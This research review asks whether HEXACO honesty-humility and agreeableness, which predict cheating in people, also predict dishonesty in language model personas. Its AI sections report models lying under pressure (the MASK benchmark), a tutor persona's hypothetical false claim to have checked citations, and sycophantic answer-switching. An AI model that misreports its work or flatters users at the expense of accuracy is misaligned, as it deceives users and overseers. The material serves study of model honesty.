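# Whether human personality traits predict which language model personas become dishonest

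## How personality models treat honesty, and what a model persona is

Psychologists describe personality with a few broad traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, which they measure with questionnaires. People who score low on one of these traits, honesty-humility, are more likely to cheat, and no other broad trait predicts cheating as well. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also present a character, or persona, which developers can make cheerful, blunt, modest or ruthless. Researchers have started to ask whether the traits that predict dishonesty in people also predict which personas lie.

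A company that runs a tutoring service on a language model (the "operator") might want a gentle, patient, accommodating tutor, and ask whether such a tutor would lie to students more than a neutral one. Common sense suggests that it might, since people who hate to upset anyone tend to shade the truth. A psychologist who uses the Big Five, the older five-dimension model of personality, could expect the opposite, because some Big Five questionnaires count frankness as part of agreeableness. A psychologist who uses HEXACO, a newer six-dimension model, would expect gentleness to matter little, because HEXACO has a separate dimension for honesty. How psychologists arrive at the dimensions helps explain why these expectations differ.

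### Where the dimensions come from

Researchers ask a large group of people to rate themselves, or someone they know well, on a long list of adjectives or short statements. They then compute the correlation between every pair of items. People who call themselves sincere also tend to call themselves modest, and tend not to call themselves greedy, so these items move together. Factor analysis summarises the whole table of correlations with a few dimensions, or factors. If the factors do not correlate with each other, the model is

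$$r_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \lambda_{ik}\lambda_{jk}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between items $i$ and $j$, $m$ is the number of factors, and $\lambda_{ik}$ is the "loading" of item $i$ on factor $k$, meaning how strongly the item goes with that factor. If "sincere" had a loading of 0.7 on some factor and "greedy" a loading of −0.6, and neither loaded on anything else, the predicted correlation between them would be −0.42.

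The formula does not fix $m$, so researchers have to judge how many factors to keep. It also does not fix the direction of the axes, because rotating the factors leaves the predicted correlations unchanged. Two teams can therefore start from similar data and end up with dimensions that share a name but differ in content, which is more or less what happened with agreeableness.

The Big Five (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) came largely from American studies that used fairly short lists of English adjectives. When researchers later used longer lists, in languages including Dutch, French, Korean and Polish, they repeatedly found six factors, though not every language yields all six. *The HEXACO Personality Inventory* describes a questionnaire that Lee and Ashton began developing in 2000 to measure these six factors: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion,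 agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience.

Extraversion, conscientiousness and openness are much the same in the Big Five and HEXACO. HEXACO adds a dimension, and Denissen, Soto and colleagues (2021) explain in *Incorporating prosocial vs. antisocial trait content in Big Five measurement* that it also rotates two of the Big Five axes, agreeableness and neuroticism. HEXACO agreeableness combines Big Five agreeableness with low neuroticism, so a bad temper lowers a person's score. HEXACO emotionality combines Big Five agreeableness with high neuroticism, and includes much of the tenderness that the Big Five counts as agreeableness.

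### The facets, side by side

Each dimension covers several facets, which are narrower traits with their own questionnaire items. The NEO-PI-R questionnaire has the most detailed standard set of facets for the Big Five. *Facet scales for agreeableness and conscientiousness* introduced the questionnaire's six agreeableness facets, after item analyses in a sample of 1,539 adults. The descriptions below paraphrase Lee and Ashton for HEXACO, and for the Big Five they mostly follow a list in *Interaction between personality traits and cerebrospinal fluid biomarkers of Alzheimer's disease pathology*, a medical paper that used the NEO-PI-R. The pairings in the last column are approximate because they are based mainly on comparing definitions.

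| Dimension | Facet | High scorers | Nearest relative in the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility (HEXACO) | Sincerity | do not flatter people to get favours | Straightforwardness |
| | Fairness | do not gain by cheating or stealing | Straightforwardness, in part |
| | Greed avoidance | care little for wealth and status | None close |
| | Modesty | claim no special treatment | Modesty |
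| Agreeableness (HEXACO) | Forgivingness | trust people again after harm | Trust |
| | Gentleness | are reluctant to judge harshly | Compliance, in part |
| | Flexibility | avoid arguments and accommodate others | Compliance |
| | Patience | are slow to anger | Low angry hostility (a neuroticism facet) |
| Agreeableness (Big Five) | Trust | believe that others mean well | Forgivingness |
| | Straightforwardness | speak frankly | Sincerity |
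| | Altruism | care actively about others' welfare | Altruism (an extra facet between dimensions) |
| | Compliance | give way in a conflict | Flexibility |
| | Modesty | play down their achievements | Modesty |
| | Tender-mindedness | feel sympathy for others | Altruism (an extra facet between dimensions) |

People who work on language models use "compliance" to mean doing what a user asks, but in personality research it is a Big Five facet about conflict. HEXACO has no compliance facet, and its closest facet is flexibility. Lee and Ashton describe people high in flexibility as accommodating others' suggestions "even when these may be unreasonable". A tutor that fit this description would give way to a student who is wrong, but it might or might not also say things it believes to be false.

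HEXACO moves straightforwardness and modesty from agreeableness, where the Big Five places them, to honesty-humility. There is decent evidence for this split at the facet level. *Uncovering the structure of agreeableness from self-report measures* (2017) analysed 1,205 people's responses to 131 items from 22 agreeableness scales and arrived at five facets: compassion, morality, trust, affability and modesty. Denissen and colleagues match morality to the NEO-PI-R's straightforwardness, and affability to its compliance. They also report that HEXACO honesty-humility goes mainly with morality and modesty, and HEXACO agreeableness mainly with trust and affability.

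Whether "agreeableness" includes any honesty depends on the questionnaire, even within the Big Five. The NEO-PI-R covers all five of those facets. The Big Five Inventory-2, a popular 60-item alternative, covers only compassion, trust and affability (which it calls respectfulness). A researcher who uses NEO-PI-R items to raise a persona's agreeableness is therefore partly asking for frankness, which the shorter inventory leaves out.

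Not everyone accepts that honesty-humility is a separate dimension of personality. *A Big-5 Model of the Hexaco-100 Items* (Replication Index, 2020), a blog analysis of the HEXACO questionnaire, describes the central disagreement as whether one broad trait underlies morality, kindness and modesty, as Big Five theorists assume, or two. Denissen and colleagues faced this question when they wrote an honesty-humility supplement for the Big Five Inventory-2. Their new scale agreed well with existing measures of honesty-humility, but it overlapped so much with the inventory's agreeableness scale that they treated it as another facet of agreeableness. However, in their first study, with 800 volunteers, they wrote items for sincerity, modesty and greed avoidance but left out fairness, the facet closest to cheating. Fairness items usually describe hypothetical temptations, such as whether you would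 steal a million dollars if nobody could catch you, and these did not suit the inventory's short phrases. They returned to fairness later, using adjectives, but the scale still has little about cheating in it, so it is a weak basis for deciding which trait cheating belongs to.

Ashton and Lee conceded in 2001 that some researchers might prefer to see honesty as "a large and peripheral element of a very broad Agreeableness factor". Their case for separating the two rests partly on a theory about cooperation, which Denissen and colleagues quote. In this theory, people high in honesty-humility cooperate even when they could get away with exploiting the other person, while people high in HEXACO agreeableness cooperate even when the other person seems to be exploiting them. Asking a model to play the gentle tutor is asking for this tolerance of other people's bad behaviour, which someone can have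 a lot of whether they are honest or dishonest themselves.

### Dark traits and warmth

The Dark Triad consists of Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate), narcissism (a sense of superiority and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness and lack of remorse). Researchers measure all three as matters of degree in the general population, not as diagnoses. Paulhus and Klaiber (2020), in *HEXACO, Dark Personalities, and Brunswik Symmetry*, add sadism to make a tetrad, and argue that HEXACO accounts for these traits much more simply than the Big Five does. In the studies they review, psychopathy is linked to all five Big Five dimensions, Machiavellianism to neuroticism and low agreeableness, and narcissism most strongly to extraversion and openness. In HEXACO, all four traits are linked to low honesty-humility. An instruction to be "Machiavellian" is therefore, in HEXACO terms, close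 to an instruction to be dishonest. If a persona given that instruction lies, the result may reflect what the model learned about the word more than any link between separate traits.

Warmth is harder to place. In the NEO-PI-R, it means friendliness towards and interest in other people, and is a facet of extraversion, not agreeableness. HEXACO has no warmth facet. Its closest content is spread over sociability (in extraversion), sentimentality (in emotionality) and altruism versus antagonism, an additional facet that Lee and Ashton created for sympathy and soft-heartedness because these traits "migrate" between honesty-humility, agreeableness and emotionality from one adjective study to the next. Training a model to sound warm therefore does not clearly raise its HEXACO agreeableness, and in people, at least, some traits associated with soft-heartedness are also associated with honesty.

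### Four behaviours that people call dishonest

The tutor might tell a student that it has checked every citation in an essay when it has checked none. This would be a self-serving lie, a false statement that benefits the speaker. What benefits a language model is less obvious than what benefits a person, but in practice the lie usually helps the model appear to have finished a task, or helps whoever deployed it. The tutor might also tell a nervous student that a dull essay was a pleasure to read, which would be a prosocial lie, meant to benefit or spare someone else. If a student insists that Napoleon died in 1831, the tutor might drop the correct date, 1821, and agree. This would be sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. If the tutor had the date wrong all along, its agreement would be a plain error.

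Both kinds of lie require the speaker to say something it believes to be false. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, accordingly define a language model's lie as a statement $S$ that differs from the model's belief $B$ and is made with the intent that someone accept $S$ as true. An error is a belief $B$ that differs from the truth. To find $B$, they ask the model the question three times in neutral terms, with extra indirect questions for yes-or-no facts, and check that the answers agree. To get $S$, they ask again in a situation that gives the model a reason to say something false, such as drafting a press statement.

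Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). A test that only scores answers as right or wrong can therefore make a knowledgeable liar look honest. Because they wanted clear cases, Ren and colleagues left out matters of opinion and anything with obvious role-play. Both exclusions matter for persona research, because many kind lies are opinions, such as "Your essay was a pleasure to read", and a persona experiment is itself role-play to some degree.

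In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a response is sycophantic only if the user signals a belief, preference or self-image, the model shifts towards it, and the shift damages what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by dropping a needed correction. Under this rule, a warm tone alone is not sycophantic, but a response can be sycophantic without saying anything false. For example, a tutor could praise an essay's two good paragraphs and not mention the ten weak ones. The distinction seems right, but this is a position paper with a pilot of 48 annotated items, so nobody yet knows how consistently people would apply the rule at scale.

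Giving way to a user can also be a matter of not knowing. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models multiple-choice questions, sampling each answer 50 or 100 times, and computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{a} \hat p(a)\log_2 \hat p(a)$$

where $\hat p(a)$ is the share of samples in which the model chose answer $a$. $H$ is zero when the model gives the same answer every time. They then suggested a different, wrong answer and counted how often the model switched. On economics questions the average switch rate was 10.1% when $H$ was zero and 37.6% when it was not. For GPT-5.4, the newest model in the set, the figures were 5.5% and 21.9%. Guo and colleagues reserve the term "pure sycophancy" for switches at zero entropy. Even those are not necessarily lies, because the pushback may have changed the model's belief along with its answer. One would have to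 ask again afterwards, in neutral terms, to find out.

Sycophancy may also be several distinct things inside the model. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text could tell the modes apart 57.8% of the time, while the model's internal activations separated them perfectly from layer 14 onward. With 948 examples and typically thousands of activation dimensions, a plane can separate the modes perfectly by chance, so the stronger evidence is probably that the separation appears only partway through the network.

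In ordinary English, "sycophancy" implies bad faith. Most of the dictionary definitions collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) describe flattery in pursuit of some advantage. HEXACO defines low sincerity in almost the same words, and one item in its questionnaire is about laughing at someone's worst jokes to get something from them. Yet the final scale, built from readers' ratings of chatbots, measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, but not insincerity. Rehani and colleagues had included items on authenticity but removed them because they performed poorly in the statistical analysis. Sycophancy in a chatbot could therefore come from something like high flexibility (it gives way) or something like low sincerity (it flatters for gain), and the two would look alike on most current tests, even though only low sincerity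 belongs to the trait that predicts cheating in people.

### Three ways to set a persona

A persona is the character that a language model presents. Every commercial chatbot has a default persona, which its developer shaped during training, and there are roughly three ways to replace it.

In **prompting**, the operator describes a persona in the instructions that the model reads before the conversation begins, such as "You are a gentle, patient tutor." The model itself doesn't change, so deleting the text removes the persona. Rehani and colleagues used instructions to make one chatbot agreeable and flattering and another inclined to challenge the user. Readers rated them 4.09 and 2.70, respectively, for sycophancy on a five-point scale. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) uses prompts to have models role-play characters and tests whether agreeable characters are more sycophantic. The weakness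 of this method is that the model may just be acting out what it associates with the words in the prompt.

Developers can give a model a persona by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, such as several thousand replies in a gentle voice. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make such replies more likely. The model then keeps the persona without being instructed to. It also learns anything else the examples have in common. If the gentle replies correct students less often, the model learns to do this too. Developers can therefore shift a persona without intending to. Rehani and colleagues cite an update that OpenAI withdrew because it made the model too sycophantic.

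**Activation steering.** As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers record these while the model handles gentle text and again while it handles harsh text, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction $v$. They then add a multiple of $v$ to the activations $h$ whenever the model runs:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{gentle}} - \bar h_{\text{harsh}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

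The weights don't change. The number $\alpha$ controls the strength and direction of the push, with negative values pushing towards harshness. Ren and colleagues improved honesty somewhat with methods of this kind. As with fine-tuning, the direction contains every difference between the two sets of text, including unwanted ones.

### What it would mean for human structure to carry over

The simplest feature of human personality that could carry over to language models is the way traits cluster. If researchers scored many personas or models on the HEXACO items, sincerity might rise and fall with modesty, and patience with forgivingness, as they do in people. Human trait dimensions summarise differences between people, not the structure of one person's mind. Finding a factor structure in language models therefore also requires a population, and the result may depend on whether that population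 consists of different models, different personas of one model, or the same persona asked repeatedly.

A separate possibility is that the same traits predict lying. One would measure honesty-humility ($H$) and HEXACO agreeableness ($A$) for each persona, count its lies in some independent test, and fit

$$\text{lying} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 H + \beta_2 A + \text{error}$$

The human pattern for cheating corresponds to a negative $\beta_1$ and a $\beta_2$ near zero. Agreeableness has no incremental validity, meaning that it does not improve the prediction once honesty-humility is known. A model could show this pattern even if its facets did not cluster as they do in humans, and its facets could also cluster that way without the model showing this pattern.

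The causal version of the claim is that changing a trait changes how much a model lies. A trait can predict lying even if this is false. Suppose that developers who train their models to sound modest also train hardest against lying. Modest models would then lie less, but making a model more modest might not make it more honest. The experiments by Rehani and colleagues also leave the causal claim open. Readers rated the chatbots' sycophancy and also their personality, using a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. Chatbots they rated as more agreeable were also rated as more sycophantic, with correlations of 0.47 in one sample and 0.26 in the next. But the researchers had varied whether the chatbots were instructed to flatter or to challenge. The correlation may well mean that flattery makes a chatbot seem agreeable, so it doesn't show whether asking a chatbot to be agreeable makes it more sycophantic.

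The tutoring company needs the causal version. Psychologists can rarely test it in people because they cannot assign someone a new personality. They can test it in a language model by making the persona gentler, keeping the model and the students the same, and counting how many more lies it tells.

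## What experiments on people show about honesty-humility and agreeableness

Psychologists can't assign personalities, so they usually measure the traits people already have, give everyone the same chance to lie, and see which traits correlate with lying. Most of these experiments are about self-serving lies told for money, which agreeableness hardly predicts. It sometimes predicts prosocial lies, but fewer experiments have covered those.

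### Counting lies without catching liars

In the most common task, participants toss a coin in private and report how it landed. One side earns them money, often about €5, and the other earns nothing. People who get the losing side can lie and claim the money at no risk. In another version, participants roll a die and say whether it showed a particular number.

The researchers never find out whether any one person lied, because some of the people who say "yes, I won" really did win. But they know the probability $p$ of winning honestly, and that is enough to estimate the proportion $d$ of a group who were prepared to lie. A "yes" comes either from someone who would say it whatever the coin showed, or from an honest person who won:

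$$P(\text{yes}) = d + (1-d)\,p \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{P(\text{yes}) - p}{1-p}$$

For example, Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2023), in *Cheating to benefit others?*, had 775 people in Germany toss a coin twice and say whether their chosen side came up both times. The chance of this is 25%, but 49% said yes, which gives

$$d = \frac{0.49 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = 0.32$$

Out of 100 such people, 32 would be willing to lie and 68 would be honest. About 17 of the 68 would win and truthfully say yes. About 8 of the 32 would also win and have no need to lie, so about 24 people would actually lie. This assumes that nobody who wins says no, which is fairly safe when winners are paid.

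The task is artificial, but it separates lies from errors, because nobody who saw tails believes the coin showed heads. It also measures what people do rather than what they admit to in a questionnaire about lying.

### Which traits go with cheating

The best single source on this is a reanalysis by Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, who pooled the raw data from 16 studies, with 5,002 responses from 4,855 people. They put each person's probability of being prepared to lie, $d_i$, into a logistic regression on that person's traits:

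$$d_i = \frac{e^{\beta_0 + \beta_1 H_i}}{1 + e^{\beta_0 + \beta_1 H_i}}$$

Here $H_i$ is the person's honesty-humility in standard deviations from the average, and $\beta_0$ can differ between studies because cheating is more common in some studies than others. They then combined this with the formula for $P(\text{yes})$, using each study's own $p$.

Heck and colleagues estimated that a person one standard deviation higher in honesty-humility has about half the odds, $d/(1-d)$, of being prepared to lie. The odds ratio, $e^{\beta_1}$, was 0.53, with a 95% credibility interval from 0.47 to 0.60.

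Suppose that someone with average honesty-humility has the $d$ of 0.32 from the German coin tosses, which gives odds of 0.32/0.68 = 0.47. For someone one standard deviation higher in honesty-humility, the odds are 0.47 × 0.53 = 0.25, so $d$ is about 0.20. For someone one standard deviation lower, the odds are 0.47/0.53 = 0.89, so $d$ is about 0.47. These figures are only illustrative, because they apply the odds ratio from one dataset to the average from another. People cheated less overall in the pooled studies (26.1%), where Heck and colleagues estimated $d$ at 14.8% for people one standard deviation above the mean and 38.1% for people one below.

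This difference looks smaller when the people who say yes include some who really won. In the illustration, about 40% of the high scorers and 60% of the low scorers would say yes, and an ordinary logistic regression on those answers would give an odds ratio of about 0.66 instead of 0.53. Many earlier studies used that kind of regression, so they underestimated the link between honesty-humility and dishonesty.

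The table gives the odds ratios from Heck and colleagues for every trait, first with the trait alone and then in a model with honesty-humility and the other traits from the same questionnaire. An odds ratio of 1 means no relationship, and the brackets give 95% intervals for the traits that matter most here.

| Trait | On its own | With honesty-humility and the other traits |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility (HEXACO) | 0.53 (0.47–0.60) | 0.53 (0.46–0.60) |
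| Emotionality (HEXACO) | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Extraversion (HEXACO) | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Agreeableness (HEXACO) | 0.91 (0.82–1.01) | 1.09 (0.97–1.23) |
| Conscientiousness (HEXACO) | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Openness (HEXACO) | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Neuroticism (Big Five) | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| Extraversion (Big Five) | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Agreeableness (Big Five) | 0.75 (0.62–0.89) | 0.97 (0.78–1.21) |
| Conscientiousness (Big Five) | 0.85 | 0.94 |
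| Openness (Big Five) | 0.80 (0.65–0.97) | 0.79 (0.64–0.97) |

People who score higher on Big Five agreeableness tend to cheat less, but this relationship nearly disappears once the model includes honesty-humility. Heck and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The hypothesis that agreeableness adds nothing beyond honesty-humility predicted the data about four times better than the hypothesis that it adds something. This is what one would expect if the frankness and modesty in Big Five agreeableness predict less cheating and the forgiving, conflict-avoiding part does not.

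For HEXACO agreeableness, which leaves out frankness, the Bayes factors favour no effect by only about 2.5 to 1. Heck and colleagues treat that as ambiguous, so the usual summary, "no effect", makes the evidence look clearer than it is. Any effect is small, though, because even if the odds ratio were 1.23, the top of its interval, one extra standard deviation of agreeableness would raise someone's $d$ only from 0.32 to about 0.37.

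Big Five openness may be an exception to the rule that no other trait predicts dishonesty once honesty-humility is in the model, since its odds ratio stayed at about 0.8. The evidence is slight (a Bayes factor of 3.5), and a model with honesty-humility alone still did much better than one that added all the Big Five traits.

### Whether the link is circular

Some honesty-humility items are almost direct questions about dishonesty, such as the fairness item about stealing a million dollars. It would be unsurprising if people who say they would steal also cheated at coin tosses. Heck and colleagues acknowledged this problem and looked at the four facets separately to see how serious it was.

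Fairness, the facet closest to cheating, had an odds ratio of 0.63, but the other facets were close behind, with 0.64 for modesty, 0.66 for sincerity and 0.67 for greed avoidance. Each facet still contributed when all four were in the same model, with odds ratios of 0.75 for fairness and modesty and 0.84 for sincerity and greed avoidance. None of the modesty items is about cheating (one is about whether the respondent is entitled to more respect than average), so the link can't come only from people who admit on the questionnaire that they would cheat and then do so.

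The order of the facets means little because each facet had only two or three items, with reliabilities between 0.60 and 0.71, and the questionnaire's designers didn't intend it for facet-level analysis. In *A lexical examination of the facets of honesty-humility*, Amenta, Galkina and colleagues (2025) developed a better measure, a checklist of 22 adjectives, and confirmed its structure in a sample of 300 people. Researchers could now pair it with a cheating task. If the result for modesty is replicated, it would be relevant to the tutoring company, which might want a modest tutor purely for its tone.

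The link between honesty-humility and cheating was no weaker in the half of the 16 studies where at least two weeks passed between the questionnaire and the task. This suggests that participants weren't behaving honestly just to be consistent with how they had recently described themselves. Age and sex don't explain the link either. The odds of cheating fell by about 14% per decade of age, but the odds ratio for honesty-humility was still 0.56 with age and sex in the model.

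Heck and colleagues found evidence against Lee and Ashton's suggestion that exploitative people (low honesty-humility) cheat most when they are also impulsive (low conscientiousness) or fearless (low emotionality). The Bayes factors against the two combinations were 14 and 23. A person's other traits apparently don't help predict cheating in these tasks once their honesty-humility is known.

One coin toss is a poor measure of character, so it matters whether people cheat consistently. In *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2025) gave 1,916 people three such tasks over up to three years. They varied the task, the size of the reward and its type, which was either money or getting out of tedious work. In most comparisons, the same people tended to cheat again, and honesty-humility was related both to how much they cheated and to how consistent they were. This supports the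 view that dishonesty is partly a stable trait. Lying to get out of tedious work is also more like a tutor falsely claiming to have checked every citation than lying to win a coin toss is.

It is less clear whether the result extends to ordinary life. Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025) point out in *The science of honesty* that most research on dishonesty covers people who decide alone and cannot get caught. Honesty-humility does predict lying in some other settings, and Thielmann and colleagues cite two studies in which it predicted whether people exaggerated their performance on an ability test. But there is much less evidence about lies that someone might detect, or lies within a continuing relationship.

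The trait scores are also self-reported, and some people know themselves better than others. *Certainty improves the predictive validity of Honesty-Humility and Dark Triad traits* (2025) reports that these scores predict cheating better among people who are certain of their answers.

### Six agreeableness scales and a dark core

Only about a third of the responses in the 2018 reanalysis came with Big Five scores, all from one short questionnaire. In *Filling in the missing pieces*, Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2024) therefore tested six measures of Big Five agreeableness, using 1,916 people and two paid cheating tasks about five weeks apart. They registered their hypotheses before analysing the data.

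Several, but not all, of the six agreeableness measures predicted cheating. None improved the prediction once honesty-humility was known, whereas honesty-humility always improved on the prediction from agreeableness alone. Hilbig and colleagues warn about "jingle fallacies", in which researchers assume that two scales measure the same thing because they have the same name.

They also included "lie scales", which are meant to catch people who describe themselves too flatteringly, for example by denying common minor faults. These scales did not predict cheating. Measures of self-control and impulsivity didn't either, so people don't seem to have cheated because they couldn't resist.

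People who scored higher on Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy or sadism cheated more. Almost all of this effect came from what the four traits have in common, which psychologists call the dark factor of personality. It is roughly a tendency to pursue one's own gain at other people's expense, together with beliefs that justify doing so. According to Hilbig and colleagues, narcissism had a small extra effect, possibly because narcissists are competitive. The dark factor overlaps heavily with low honesty-humility, so the link between dark traits and cheating is largely the same result as the earlier one. If personas worked in the same way, which dark trait an operator asked for would make little difference to their honesty.

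Beliefs about how dishonest other people are may help explain how the dark factor leads to lying. Shalvi and colleagues describe experiments in which people high in this trait expected others to be more dishonest, even when a correct guess earned them a bonus. People who expected more dishonesty were more likely to consider it justifiable, and then to be dishonest themselves.

Cynicism does not seem to have much effect on lying by itself. *Do cynics lie to avoid exploitation, to exploit others, or not at all?* (2025) reports two studies in which cynical people lied more, both in hypothetical scenarios and in a behavioural task. The effect in the task was smaller, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for honesty-humility and the dark factor. Results from hypothetical scenarios therefore need caution, because they made cynicism look more important than it was for real behaviour.

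The separate dark traits may still matter for how people lie. *The Dark Tetrad and academic dishonesty* (2026), a systematic review of research on students, describes a study by Baughman and Jonason in which people high in Machiavellianism put more effort into their lies, and people high in narcissism were more convinced that others believed them. The associations were weak (0.18 and 0.14 in standardised units). A coin-toss task can't detect these differences because participants can lie in it with a single word.

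### Lies that spare someone's feelings

Lupoli and colleagues (2017) studied a situation close to that of the tutor who praises a dull essay. Participants read a badly written essay and gave feedback to its writer. In one study, the researchers made some participants feel compassion for the writer, and these participants gave more inflated feedback. In another, people who were more compassionate by disposition did the same. In both studies, this was partly because compassionate people put more weight on preventing emotional harm.

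This is one of the few experiments on people that answers something like the causal question. Making people feel more compassion, without changing their personality, led them to give inflated feedback. Compassion is part of Big Five agreeableness but mostly falls outside HEXACO agreeableness, so the result doesn't show whether patient, forgiving people would also inflate their feedback.

Paul, Lee and Ashton (2022), in *Who tells prosocial lies?*, used the same kind of task to test the HEXACO traits. Participants gave marks and written comments on an essay, with some of this feedback going to the writer and some only to the experimenter. The difference between the two shows how much participants changed their stated opinion to please the writer. Without that comparison, one couldn't tell a kind liar from someone who liked the essay.

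People high in HEXACO agreeableness lied more for the writer's benefit, and their feedback was kinder and less truthful. Honesty-humility was also weakly associated with more prosocial lying and kinder feedback, even though it is associated with less cheating. Paul and colleagues concluded that an unconditional aversion to lying is not a core part of honesty-humility.

The result for agreeableness is more robust than the one for honesty-humility. Thielmann and colleagues note that when the analysis included all six HEXACO traits, the link between honesty-humility and overly kind feedback became negligible, and only agreeableness still predicted this kind of lie. This reverses the usual pattern, in which honesty-humility predicts dishonesty beyond the other traits and agreeableness does not.

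This result is easy to overinterpret because HEXACO agreeableness includes a reluctance to judge others harshly, and the experiment asks people to judge a bad essay. That is about as circular as using the fairness items to predict cheating. Still, the result corrects the HEXACO-based expectation that gentleness should matter little. That expectation is about right for a tutor's claim to have checked the citations, but probably wrong for its praise of the essay.

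*Selective (dis)honesty* (Cantarero and Białek, 2025) examined what people think of someone who gives overly positive feedback on poor work. Across two studies with 886 participants, people judged the kind liar to be more moral than the honest critic, but they preferred the honest critic when choosing someone to give feedback to themselves or others. They were more inclined to choose the liar when the recipient took criticism badly. So even if one sides with the people receiving the feedback, whether a gentle tutor's white lies are a fault depends on the student.

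### Lies that earn money for someone else

A prosocial lie can also earn money for someone else. In the German coin-toss study, Thielmann and colleagues randomly assigned whether a "yes" earned €5 for the participant, for another participant in the study, or for a children's charity. If honesty-humility is mainly about not exploiting people, it should stop predicting honesty when a lie helps a good cause, and high scorers might even lie more.

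The charity and the other participant differed in need, but also in that one is an organisation and the other a person. Thielmann and colleagues therefore ran a second study, with 737 people in the UK, in which the money always went to an individual. Participants thought of a number from 1 to 8, saw a random number on the screen, and said whether the two matched. An honest participant had a 12.5% chance of reporting a match. Depending on the condition, a "yes" earned £4 for the participant, for someone with an average income, or for someone below the poverty level. The table below gives the proportion prepared to lie in each condition, and the odds ratio for one standard deviation of honesty-humility.

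| Study | Who gained | Prepared to lie | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, coin | Participant | 36% | 0.77 (0.54–1.10) |
| | Another participant | 31% | 0.65 (0.41–1.01) |
| | Children's charity | 31% | 0.92 (0.63–1.35) |
| UK, number | Participant | 47% | 0.64 (0.47–0.86) |
| | Person on average income | 31% | 0.67 (0.48–0.95) |
| | Person in poverty | 39% | 0.59 (0.42–0.83) |

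In the UK study, people high in honesty-humility lied less no matter who gained from the lie, and if anything the link was strongest when the money went to someone poor. In the German study, the link was close to zero when the money went to a charity. This is only weak evidence that honest people make an exception for good causes, because the differences between the three German conditions were well within chance (p = 0.49). The German study also didn't find a clear link for selfish lies, although dozens of other studies had led researchers to expect one.

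The odds ratios, averaged across the two studies with more weight on the more precise estimates, are roughly 0.69 for selfish lies, 0.66 for lies that help someone not known to be in need, and 0.72 for lies that help a charity or a poor person. These averages are crude because the studies used different tasks and beneficiaries, but they give little reason to think that honest people relax their standards when someone else gets the money.

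There is some contrary evidence in a summary of the team's wider research project, *Engel und Dämonen auf dem Boden der Tatsachen* ("angels and demons on the ground of facts"), hosted by the German funding agency DFG. According to the summary, honesty-humility predicted less lying in every study except one where needy people profited. The latest publication it lists is from 2021, so it probably predates the UK result. The exception also shrank with more data and a corrected analysis. The odds ratio for the charity was 1.08 in an early analysis of the first 266 German participants, which used the wrong winning probability, and 0.92 with the correct probability and all 775 people.

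Other experiments suggest that the link between honesty-humility and honesty is weaker, but still present, when lying helps someone else. Thielmann and colleagues reanalyzed data from a 2017 study by Klein and others, and found that honesty-humility correlated at −0.35 with purely selfish lying and at −0.16 with lying that only helped another participant. Shalvi and colleagues describe two studies by Ng and others (2022) in which honesty-humility predicted less cheating for personal gain but did not predict cheating for the greater good. In those studies, people who stuck to moral rules in a set of dilemmas cheated less in both cases. So there may well be a trait that makes people averse to lying itself, and honesty-humility may only partly capture it.

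HEXACO agreeableness had no clear effect on lying in either of Thielmann and colleagues' studies, whoever gained from the lie. Agreeable people give kinder feedback on bad essays, but there is no sign that they are more willing to lie about a coin toss to get €5 for a stranger. The claim that they tell more prosocial lies is therefore too broad.

### Why the two tasks may disagree

Telling the truth has different consequences in the two tasks. An honest "no" in the coin task means only that a charity doesn't gain €5, while an honest opinion of the essay hurts someone's feelings. Lupoli and colleagues found that concern about emotional harm explained part of the inflated feedback, and the coin task gives people no reason for that concern. This may also be why agreeableness matters only for the essay, since agreeable people avoid friction with others and the coin task doesn't risk any.

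Thielmann and colleagues suspect the important factor is whether the liar interacts with the person who benefits. In both their studies, participants acted alone and the beneficiary did nothing. In *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness*, Ścigała, Schild and Zettler (2020) studied an interaction in which people could repay another person's trust by misreporting an outcome at their own expense. Some people high in honesty-humility did so, whereas low scorers lied only for their own profit. The result did not fully replicate when the researchers recruited people from a different website, and they call their conclusions preliminary.

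Interaction can't be the whole explanation. Shalvi and colleagues describe a game in which a witness can lie to cover up someone else's cheating, and both benefit from the lie. People high in honesty-humility were still less likely to lie, although a fair number did. Perhaps they distinguished protecting a cheat from encouraging a bad writer, or a lie that also benefited them from one that didn't.

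The essay task also leaves more room for interpretation. Anyone who misreports a coin flip knows they are doing so. But an essay has no correct mark, so someone who privately thinks it deserves 3 out of 10 can tell the writer 5 and regard this as tact, or as giving the benefit of the doubt. If people high in honesty-humility avoid what they themselves consider lying, they could report the coin flip accurately and still mark the essay generously.

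Psychologists read these results differently because they disagree about what honesty-humility is. Lee and Ashton describe it as "an unwillingness to deceive or exploit for self-interest" more than a refusal to lie under any circumstances, and Paul and colleagues' essay results fit that description. Shalvi and colleagues conclude from the money tasks that people high in the trait put honesty above helping others. That conclusion is reasonable for the UK study, where a lie would have helped someone in poverty, but too strong for kind feedback, where high scorers were at least as willing to lie as everyone else.

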